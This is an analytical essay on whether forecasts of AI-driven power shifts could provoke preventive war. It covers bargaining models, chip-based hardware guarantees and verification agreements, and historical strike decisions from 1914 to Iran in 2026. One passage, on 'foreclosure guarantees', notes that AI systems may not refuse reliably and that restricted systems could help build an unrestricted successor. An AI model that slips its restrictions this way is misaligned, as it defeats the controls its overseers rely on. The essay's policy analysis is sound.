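Some kinds of power are hard to give up because a government can't, for example, make its engineers forget what they know. Chadefaux considers this a smaller problem than it seems, because knowledge and morale win wars only in combination with material resources, which a state can limit. For AI, this suggests limiting chips and data centres, although better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit less effective.

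Power can also come in large, indivisible units, such as a first nuclear weapon. If a state can't build half of a decisive AI system, its only way to reassure a rival may be to scrap the whole programme. That might leave it so weak that it would have to worry about the rival breaking its promises instead.

A settlement is also harder to reach when the source of power is valuable in itself. Chadefaux doubts, for example, that China would give up economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Fearon had found in an earlier model that states can avoid war even when the territory they divide also makes them stronger, provided both states are equally patient. If the rising state cares less about the future than its rival does, it may refuse to make large sacrifices now, even though its later growth would make up for them. Commercial AI is also valuable in itself, since the data centres that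 add to national power bring in revenue too. A government under pressure to deliver growth before the next election may be unwilling to agree to slow AI development.

A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against every other country. In Chadefaux's three-country model, that loss can be large enough to make war the better choice even with complete information. If the United States and China capped their AI programmes, each would have to consider what countries outside the agreement might do.

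Leaders may also face resistance at home. In 1930 someone tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a second naval treaty that many in the army and on the political right saw as a betrayal. And a later leader may abandon an earlier leader's agreement.

### Building the limits into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI hardware, suggest making such agreements harder to break with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that could verify how the chip had been used and block uses that broke agreed rules. The technology is still a proposal, and states would need to trust its design and manufacture.

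States could use a shared forecast to agree on ways to preserve the balance of power. They could cap the computing power used to train a model, or cap the model's measured abilities. A cap on training is easier to check, but better algorithms would let states get more out of the same computing power, and the state with more chips could still use them to speed up AI research. A cap on abilities addresses the danger more directly, but requires tests that a government can't cheat. The most ambitious option would be to move all frontier AI development into a joint international project.

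The leading state could also share its models. In the running example, sharing them prevents a war if it keeps the declining state's chance of winning above 0.34. If the declining state only rents the model over the internet, it is relying on another promise, that the leader won't later withdraw access. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting the model on the recipient's own protected chips, so that the leader couldn't take it back and the recipient couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards.

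Another option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to renew an operating licence for the chips. The lagging state could bargain with its veto even if it never used it. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less violent version of MAIM, since each side could stop the other's programme without attacking it.

The leading state would probably prefer a narrower promise, called a sovereignty guarantee. The state would continue to develop AI but agree not to build anything that undermined other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Verifying this could mean monitoring a country's entire research system, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries would threaten a deterrent.

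The lagging state has good reason to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early. If it accepts a narrower promise about particular weapons and an unforeseen weapon appears later, it will have to renegotiate from a much weaker position. In the running example, it can secure 5 by fighting this year but only 1 by fighting next year. A shared forecast of a large shift therefore makes the lagging state less willing to accept the narrower promise.

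Once states agree on limits, they have to decide how tightly to bind themselves. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would enforce the rules, and no state could change the rules alone. A state able to make its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing new ones without the restrictions, but this would take time, so power would shift more slowly and other states would have warning and a chance to react.

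Under a verification agreement, the chips would only report on compliance, and any state could quit at once. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than binding rules, because if one state quit, the others could immediately do the same. With binding rules, a state that secretly found a way around them could get far ahead while its rivals were still bound. Binding rules would be more stable if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive strategic advantage, which Aarne and Petrie do not consider particularly plausible at present.

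They also model whether states would keep such an agreement. If winning an AI race is worth one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning, they find that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. As a rough calculation, suppose the existing balance is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Defecting is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is slightly more than keeping the agreement. A government that feared catastrophe more than defeat would stay in. But if a new forecast raised the first defector's chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement could collapse.

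### Keeping the advantage but promising not to use it

A state could instead keep its lead and try to convince its rivals that it would never use that lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and examine how the United States might make it credible. They identify two main difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be too small to restrain a far stronger United States. The type-shift problem is that its leaders or their aims may change.

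One way to make a promise believable is to attach a cost to it. A sunk cost is something the state spends now and never gets back. Paying it often shows sincerity, because an insincere state would not think it worthwhile. It fails here because a state that secretly plans to exploit its dominance has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a sincere state does, so it will pay just as readily. Patell and Guest show that any sunk cost high enough to deter the insincere state would also deter the sincere one. What they call installment costs, which fall due in later years whatever the state does, fail for the same reason.

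A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, provided it exceeds the gain from breaking it. In the running example, that gain is about 1.44 years of the region's entire income. If the declining state's chance of winning were to fall to zero, the gain would be about 3.44 years of income, so a forecast of greater dominance would require a much larger penalty.

Patell and Guest doubt that the usual penalty for breaking a public pledge, a damaged reputation, would be enough to deter a breach. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

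A state could also deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, because the state gets the deposit back by keeping its promise. If the deposit were cash, the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States would house many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The deposit could then stay in place indefinitely, as it would need to in the running example, where the gain from breaking the promise is the same every year.

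The right size for such a deposit is hard to determine, because an amount that is politically painful today might be trivial to an economy that AI has transformed. A dominant state might also take its chips back by force, although the host could destroy them first.

A large enough penalty would work without revealing what the leading state wants. In Patell and Guest's model, restrained and aggressive leading states both accept the penalty and then keep the peace. A rival would only have to judge whether the penalty was real and large enough, not whether American leaders were sincere.

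The second approach is to remove the ability to attack, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to help with an attack. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret systems existed. The restricted systems could also produce dangerous inventions during ordinary research, or help build a successor without the same restrictions.

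Weapons could also have built-in limits. A missile could be designed to fire only after an enemy attack, or to disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The airspace limit is simpler to enforce because the missile only has to determine its location. To fire only after an attack, it would have to detect one correctly even if its own side or the enemy was trying to deceive it. Such limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the arsenal.

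Some measures need no new technology. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions about first strikes and covert action, and AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think each of these would be weak alone but several together might be enough. They also warn that some reassurances could backfire. If the Pentagon tried to calm rivals by loosening its secrecy rules for weapons derived from AI, foreign governments might take the change as an alarming forecast that such weapons were on the way.

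### How doubt makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest give a simple condition for the type-shift problem. Let c be what a rival would lose in a preventive war, and let V be what it would lose if a dominant United States turned on it. Suppose the rival trusts today's American leaders but sees a probability p that American aims will become aggressive. It holds back only if

p ≤ c / V.

If an American attack would be five times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, the rival can tolerate a 20% chance of such a change.

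This assumes that American dominance is certain. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance of it, the expected loss from waiting is half as large, and the rival can tolerate a 40% chance that American aims will change. A better forecast that removed this doubt could therefore lead to an attack, as in step two, even if the rival's opinion of American intentions stayed the same.

This extension of the formula fits Patell and Guest's broader conclusion that making restraint credible is difficult when a rival is certain the United States will gain overwhelming capabilities, and more feasible when the rival has realistic doubts. A government that benefits from its rival's doubt should therefore arrange stronger guarantees before the doubt disappears.

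### When learning prolongs a war

If two sides go to war because they disagree about their strength, fighting should eventually bring their estimates closer together and make a settlement easier. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) models wars in which power is also shifting. In that model, learning through fighting can prolong the war, and a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

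In the running example, suppose the two states are already fighting because they misjudged each other's present strength. The declining state also thinks there is a one-in-four probability that its future chance of winning will fall to 0.2, and otherwise expects it to fall to 0.4. The average is 0.35, just above the strike threshold. If the fighting only corrects the misjudgement, and continuing the war is still worth 5, the declining state can accept peace. If it also learns from the fighting that its chance of winning will fall to 0.2, it has a reason to continue even though the original disagreement is over.

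In Wolford and colleagues' model, a state's war aims also grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong. The same could happen with sabotage of an AI programme. If the programme recovered faster than expected, the attacker would learn that limited sabotage could not stop the shift in power, and might expand its campaign instead of ending it.

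## Check the reasoning against past decisions to strike or hold back

Some governments that had to decide whether to strike a rival have since opened their records. The cases below show what advisers told leaders about the rival's future power, how sure the advisers were, and what the leaders did. Only the American estimates from 2002 and 2007 have formal confidence labels (high, moderate or low). In the other cases, we infer confidence from how advisers talked and how wide a range of dates they gave.

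| Case | Forecast | Confidence | Decision | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Russia would complete its army programme around 1917, and Germany might then be unable to win | Generals very sure, no formal label | Germany risked war | Unknown, because the war interrupted the programme |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | First Soviet bomb probably in 1953; later, 200 bombs by 1954 | No formal label, dates three years apart | No strike | First test in 1949; stockpile forecast roughly right |
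| United States and China, 1963–64 | First test probably after the end of 1964 | Analysts said they could not be very confident | No strike | Test in October 1964, with limited effect on the balance of power |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Osirak reactor would soon start and could supply bombs | Prime minister sure, intelligence chiefs doubtful | Israel struck | Disputed; Iraq then began a secret weapons programme |
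| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Nuclear weapon likely by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | United States invaded | Wrong |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor almost ready and meant for weapons | High that it was a reactor, low that it was part of a weapons programme | United States chose diplomacy, Israel struck | Reactor confirmed, weapons purpose likely but unproven |
| United States and Iran, 2007 | Weapons work halted in 2003, bomb material possible by 2010 to 2015 | High for the halt, moderate that it still held in mid-2007 | No strike | Halt largely confirmed |
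| Iran, 2025–26 | US agencies: not building a bomb. Israel: could soon have one | No label in the public US judgement | Israel and the United States struck | Unsettled |

### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

In December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser that war was inevitable, "the sooner, the better", according to a record in *The War Council (December 1912)* from German History in Documents and Images. He expected the army's position to keep worsening because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. Admiral Tirpitz wanted another year and a half to prepare the navy, and no war followed at that time.

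In the spring of 1914, Moltke told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would complete its arms buildup in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war, according to Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*. This account comes from Jagow's later recollection, but Moltke had said much the same to his Austrian counterpart that May.

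The prediction about Russia's army was reasonable. The programme that Russia adopted in the summer of 1914 would have enlarged its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. No one can know whether Germany could still have won by then, because the war began before Russia could carry out the programme.

German generals also thought their chances of winning were good in 1914. According to Lambi's *Epilogue*, they believed that the Russian army lacked confidence, that a change in the length of military service had weakened the French army, and that German artillery was better than that of either country. The army saw an opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. This fits the model, in which a strike depends on both how strong the declining state is now and how weak it will become.

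Moltke's belief that war was inevitable probably mattered as much as the date. In the running example, a declining state's strike threshold is 0.54 instead of 0.34 if it thinks it will have to fight next year anyway. Moltke's belief had little to do with the Russian programme. His uncle, who held the same post until 1888, had considered a two-front war inevitable a few years after the Franco-Prussian War, according to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*.

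Historians disagree about how much the forecast influenced civilian leaders. Ferguson says Moltke persuaded both them and the Kaiser in the summer of 1914. *The First World War*, a history of the last years of the Habsburg monarchy, contrasts what Moltke urged with the attitude of the political leadership. Marc Trachtenberg, in an essay that H-Diplo/ISSF summarises, thinks the historian Fritz Fischer read too much into the German documents, but agrees with the standard view that this was a preventive war.

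### Two times the United States held back

In July 1949, US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one that August. The American monopoly ended while many officials thought they had years left, so any plan to hold off striking until the last safe moment would have waited too long.

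Officials debated preventive war more seriously after the Soviet atomic test. In April 1950, NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, used a CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954. It warned that a surprise attack on that scale could do the United States grave damage, but it still rejected preventive war. It argued that an American atomic attack probably would not force a surrender, and that Soviet forces would still be able to dominate most of Europe and Asia afterwards. It also said that many Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant.

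The idea survived for several more years. In September 1950 President Truman publicly called preventive war "the weapon of dictators", and the Air Force suspended a general who had spoken in favour of it. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The Eisenhower administration ruled out preventive war around the end of that year.

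The Soviet Union had about 150 bombs in 1954 by later estimates, so the stockpile forecast was fairly good. This roughly accurate forecast of a very large shift did not lead to war, even though the United States was far ahead. In the model, the harm from war explains this, and that harm would have been enormous for American allies in Europe.

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Meanwhile, State Department planners forecast that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify action that would bring great political damage or military risks.

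The date of China's first nuclear test remained uncertain almost until it happened. In August 1964, new photographs convinced US intelligence analysts that a site at Lop Nor was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But they thought China lacked the material for a bomb, so they expected no test until after the end of the year, though they said the evidence did not allow a very confident estimate. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation. China tested its bomb on 16 October, using enriched uranium instead of the plutonium the analysts had expected.

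A better estimate of the date would probably have changed nothing, because the advisers had already decided they could accept the result. The State Department's forecast proved broadly right. China had no missile that could reach the American mainland for about another fifteen years, and in the 1970s it became a partner of the United States against the Soviet Union.

### Israel and the Osirak reactor

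On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said the reactor would start within months and could supply material for bombs as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Begin wanted to strike before the reactor started, to avoid spreading radiation over Baghdad.

The heads of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and of military intelligence opposed the raid, partly because they thought an Iraqi bomb was still years away, but Begin overruled them. The attack gave rise to the Begin doctrine, which Makovsky (2012) describes in *The Silent Strike* as the rule that no Israeli adversary in the Middle East may acquire a nuclear weapon. A leader who follows such a rule needs far less certainty about a programme before striking than one who weighs each case on its merits.

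Iraq was also a relatively safe target. It had no border with Israel, could not retaliate with ballistic missiles and was already at war with Iran. INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, by David Siman-Tov and Amos Yadlin, who was Israel's military intelligence chief in 2007, gives these as reasons why Israel expected no second front.

It is still unclear whether the raid made Israel safer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower technical route. If so, Begin's forecast was partly wrong when he acted on it, and his attack helped make it come true. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

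### Iraq and the estimate of October 2002

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. It ended with a list of how confident they were in their findings (*Key Judgments*, entered in the Congressional Record by King, 2003). The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons, and that it could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough bomb material. They had only moderate confidence in their forecast that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

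(An online copy, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), has the headings in the wrong places, so the forecast of the date appears there under "low confidence".)

The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed even with the moderate judgement. It thought the evidence did not show a coherent effort to restart the nuclear programme, so it refused to predict a date. Most agencies relied partly on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which they believed were for enriching uranium. The bureau thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets.

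The agencies had low confidence in their judgments about what leaders feared most, including when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons and whether he would secretly attack the United States or share weapons with al-Qaeda. They also thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, but would probably attempt them if he expected an invasion that threatened his regime. A reader could therefore have found a reason against war in the same estimate.

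The timing suggests that the estimate did more to justify the war than to prompt it. Senators requested it in September 2002, when a debate about military action was already under way, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry. The agencies had never written such an estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. But in a draft from July, the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), analysts had already concluded that Iraq was trying to rebuild banned programmes.

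The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out "We judge that", so the claim sounded more certain and was no longer marked as a judgement.

President Bush argued in October 2002 that waiting for final proof against Iraq was too dangerous, because it might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion still began less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

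Michael Hayden, who became director of the CIA in 2006, denies that political pressure produced the error. In the Bangor Daily News article *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011), he calls it "a clean swing and a miss". Sincere analysts can supply a justification for war as easily as dishonest ones, so his denial, even if correct, does not show how the estimate affected the decision.

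### The Syrian reactor of 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. They showed a North Korean-type nuclear reactor. After the intelligence error about Iraq's weapons, Bush wanted to be sure, so the CIA checked the photographs against satellite images and asked two outside groups to examine the evidence, telling one of them to prove that the building was not a reactor. Zenko reports in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* that the best alternative explanation this group could find was a fake reactor.

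Hayden then told Bush that he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor, and low confidence that the reactor was part of a nuclear weapons programme.

The last label was low because the CIA had not found a plant to extract plutonium or any work on a warhead. Hayden writes that he nevertheless told Bush the reactor was part of a weapons programme, since nobody could think of another use for it. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a senior intelligence official told reporters that the labels showed how much evidence lay behind each judgement and did not mean "more or less sure".

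Even reporters at the briefing found this hard to follow, and they kept asking how officials could believe something with low confidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Cloak and stagger* called the episode linguistic fumbling and linked it to similar confusion over Iran.

Bush told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Makovsky writes that, after hearing the words "low confidence", Bush no longer felt he had the political cover for a strike. He planned instead to send Syria an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under international supervision.

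Bush had other reasons to hold back. Zenko thinks Bush's main concern was the danger to American interests in the region if he attacked another Muslim country. The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror* reports that Bush wrote in his memoir that he feared "severe blowback" from bombing without warning. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, expected a wider war and had lost faith in Israel's army after its fight with Hezbollah in 2006. Vice President Cheney argued for an American strike, but The Forward reports that nobody raised a hand when Bush asked who agreed with him.

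Participants dispute whether the confidence label was meant to influence the decision. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had shaped his briefing to discourage a strike, but Hayden denies this. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011), written by three participants in the deliberations, calls Woodward's account misleading.

Olmert had the same evidence and made the opposite decision. He said Hayden's missing weapons team might be hidden inside a secretive Syrian research centre. Even if nobody could guarantee that the team existed, he considered the programme an existential threat to Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*. He also feared that Syria would use negotiations to delay until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

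Yadlin and Siman-Tov write that Israel and the United States shared all their information and differed only in how they interpreted it. Israel considered a hostile reactor close to home unacceptable, whereas the Americans thought Syria still needed time to extract plutonium and build a missile. The two governments also expected different consequences from a strike. Israeli analysts correctly predicted that President Assad would not retaliate if Israel kept quiet, because he could then deny that he had lost a secret reactor.

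One piece of evidence can support both decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a strike would do Israel 1 unit of harm and a Syrian bomb would do it 10. Striking is then worthwhile for Israel if the chance of a weapons programme is above 10%. Suppose a strike would do the United States 1.5 units of harm, because it is already fighting two wars, and a Syrian bomb would do it 2. Striking is then worthwhile for the United States only if the chance is above 75%. If both governments put the chance at 90%, both should strike. But if American leaders take "low confidence" to mean a 50% chance, they hold back, while Israel strikes at either 50% or 90%.

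The lack of evidence that Syria could make reactor fuel turned out to be misleading. Woodward reported that the CIA knew of no way for Syria to fuel the reactor. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis could not understand why this had reassured anyone, since the agencies might not have known where to look. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that in 2026, after Assad's fall, the IAEA established that Syria had been building a reactor and had also had a fuel fabrication plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* adds that inspectors found about 55 tons of uranium fuel rods.

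The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor could have produced material for nuclear weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). This supports Hayden's belief more than the label he gave it, but does not prove that Syria had begun to design a bomb.

### Iran from 2007 to 2026

The US estimate on Iran discussed in step four came out three months after Israel's strike on Syria. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. They also had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

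The agencies were using "nuclear weapons programme" narrowly, but many readers concluded that the danger had passed. An intelligence official at the 2008 briefing explained that Iran had stopped only its warhead design work and was still enriching uranium and developing missiles. He blamed an "unfortunate choice of words" in a text that the agencies had not expected to publish.

Confidence can also fall without new evidence. Hayden recalls that earlier in 2007 analysts planned to repeat their old judgement that Iran was determined to get a bomb, but to lower their confidence in it from high to medium. They had no evidence against the judgement, but their information was getting old.

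Bush wrote in his memoir that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He asked how he could explain bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. He also doubted that a strike would work and feared its effect on Iraq, so the estimate may only have strengthened his existing inclination not to strike. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran's coordinated weapons work had indeed taken place before the end of 2003, though some activities continued later.

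A similar judgement by American intelligence in 2025 did not restrain the president. In March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not restarted the programme suspended in 2003. Israel attacked Iran in June. When reporters reminded President Trump of the testimony, he said he did not care what Gabbard had said and that Iran was very close to a bomb. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites a few days later.

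Much had changed besides the president. In 2007 Iran had almost no highly enriched uranium, but by 2025 it had enough for several bombs if enriched a little further. Israel's earlier attacks had also weakened Iran's air defences. Leaders could accept that Iran had not decided to build a bomb and still worry about how quickly it could build one.

The dispute over confidence continued after the strikes. In a preliminary assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency suggested that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only months. Officials dismissed the assessment partly because the agency had marked it as low confidence. Trump insisted that the strikes had obliterated the programme.

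On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. According to Sullivan's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), Trump's stated aims included ensuring that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. The two sides had a preliminary peace deal by June, but American strikes had resumed by July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that US intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position.

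The war has slowed Iran's programme but not clearly ended it. In February 2026, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs after further processing (Jakes, 2026, *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*). By September, a site called Pickaxe Mountain was causing new alarm, and Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike it (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*).

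The attacks have also made forecasting harder. Murphy's *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026) reports that a year after the first strikes, Iran had still not told the IAEA what had happened to the bombed sites or the uranium stored there. Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program despite Trump's claims* (2026) reports that in November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. A government that strikes because of an uncertain forecast may therefore have even less information for its next decision.

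In September, US assessments suggested that Iran's leaders also believed the fighting had given them a better understanding of their own military strengths and the limits of American pressure, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). They were determined to continue the war. This resembles the result in Wolford and colleagues' model that learning during a war can prolong it, although the leaders' belief may be mistaken.

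### When confidence affected the decision

Bush is the only leader here who clearly treated confidence in the intelligence as a condition for attacking, and he did so only in 2007. In 2003 he had gone to war over a nuclear forecast that his agencies held with moderate confidence and one of them rejected. By 2007, the failure in Iraq had made him more careful about intelligence, but also made another war much less attractive. A leader who doesn't want to fight can demand proof that he knows the agencies lack, so his demand may be a result of his decision as much as a cause of it.

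Israeli leaders struck Iraq and Syria despite doubts about whether either country was close to having a nuclear bomb. They feared the worst case more than a mistaken strike, and expected retaliation to be limited. In 2025 Trump also gave more weight to what Iran could do than to his intelligence agencies' view of what it had decided to do. It would have taken much more doubt about the forecast to stop governments like these from attacking.

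The American decisions not to attack the Soviet Union and China show that even a firm forecast may not lead to war. By 1950 officials were sure that the Soviet arsenal would grow. They held back because they expected war to be ruinous, or because they thought they could live with a stronger rival. Their confidence about what a strike would achieve probably mattered more than their confidence in the forecast.

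These decisions loosely fit the rule from step two that a forecast matters most to a government close to the threshold. The United States in 2007 is the best candidate for such a government, since its leaders agreed about the reactor but disagreed about whether to attack. Even so, Bush might have refused even with high confidence in all four judgements, because the vice president favoured a strike but almost every other adviser opposed it.

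### Limits of the historical evidence

Eight cases are too few to show how often a forecast leads to war. They also provide less evidence than eight independent decisions would, because some influenced others. The success at Osirak shaped Israel's policy towards Syria, and the error over Iraq made the United States more cautious in 2007.

Most of the cases considered here involve a strong state and a much weaker one. Israel and the United States could bomb Iraq or Syria without risking their own survival. Only Germany in 1914 and the United States in the early Cold War faced rivals of comparable strength. Germany went to war, and the United States held back.

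Decisions not to strike are also easy to miss. A leader who rejects an attack in a private conversation may leave no record, whereas the bombing of a reactor leaves behind memoirs, inquiries and satellite pictures. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Historians know about this because the American wrote it down. If governments have often held back because they doubted a forecast, the known cases understate how often low confidence prevents war.

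The surviving accounts are also biased. Bush, Cheney, Olmert and Hayden all described the Syrian decision after they knew how it turned out, and each had a reputation to protect. Intelligence that arrived too late to affect a decision can look decisive in a memoir, especially if it later proved right.

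## Check it against statistical studies and experiments

Statistical studies can include the many years in which a state declined and nobody attacked, which histories of famous crises leave out. Experiments can change one feature of a forecast and keep everything else the same.

### Does expected decline lead to war?

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classes about 23 of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 (29%) as pre-emptive or preventive. That is far fewer than A. J. P. Taylor's view would suggest, although Taylor was writing only about the great powers. The figure combines two motives, and because it covers only wars, it can't show whether a preventive motive makes war more likely. The same motive might be just as common in years without a war.

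*Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke, 2003) addressed that problem by defining the motive in a measurable way and estimating its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present when states fought, but it had no consistent effect on whether they did.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson reached the opposite conclusion, mentioned in step two, that a state's expected rise makes an attack on it more likely. They argued that a proper test needs to measure what leaders expected, not just how power had already changed. They therefore built a statistical model that predicts states' future power and used it to estimate each state's expected chance of winning a later war.

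The model's predictions may differ from what leaders believed. It could predict a rise in a rival's power that no minister noticed, or miss a new railway that alarmed a general staff. The threat of war could also cause the shift in power, since a state that expects to be attacked has a reason to arm. Its growing army would then look like the cause of the war.

The two results may be compatible if only a few declines are large enough to matter. Suppose the usual risk of war between two states is 0.5% a year. Suppose also that, among pairs in which one side expects to decline, 2% face a shift beyond the strike threshold, which raises their risk to 20%. The average risk for declining pairs is then about 0.9%. In 1,000 observations, that means about nine wars instead of five, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. A study that treats all declines alike could therefore miss a real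 effect. But the theory's ability to explain both results is not yet strong evidence for it.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extends Lemke's study of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and presents evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. Higher interest makes it harder for a rising state to buy off its rival with borrowed money, which fits the point in step one that doing so could prevent a war.

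The same paper's model implies that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. In the simple example from step two, only the average matters, so a 10% chance that the declining state's odds fall from 0.6 to zero is no worse than a certain fall to 0.54. If the paper's model is right, an analyst who reports only the average of an AI forecast leaves out the extreme shifts that are most likely to cause a war. However, the paper's historical evidence concerns interest rates and does not test this implication.

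Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem more directly in a laboratory. Pairs of people played a two-stage game in which the rising power made an offer and the declining power either accepted it or fought. The rising power's odds of winning increased between the stages. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself. High costs of fighting almost eliminated such wars, provided the rising power's first offer was large enough.

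Letting the players communicate or play repeatedly also reduced preventive wars. The simple theory doesn't explain why communication alone helps, since talking doesn't make a promise binding. Perhaps people dislike breaking their word, or trust others more after speaking to them. Governments may be less trusting than players in a laboratory, who risk only a little money.

### Which nuclear programmes came under attack

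In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied a narrower kind of preventive action. They collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Actual attacks are rare. In a later chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which somebody targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Including attacks that governments only considered gives researchers more cases, though some of these will have left no record.

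Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking in the way earlier writers had argued. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A forecast of what a rival would do with a weapon may therefore matter more than a forecast of when it will have one.

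One of their main estimates, for violent conflict, is 2.845 in the units of their statistical model, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is unlikely to be zero, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020, another team reran the original code on the original data and got the same number, which rules out a simple calculation error. The team did not check whether the result holds under other reasonable methods.

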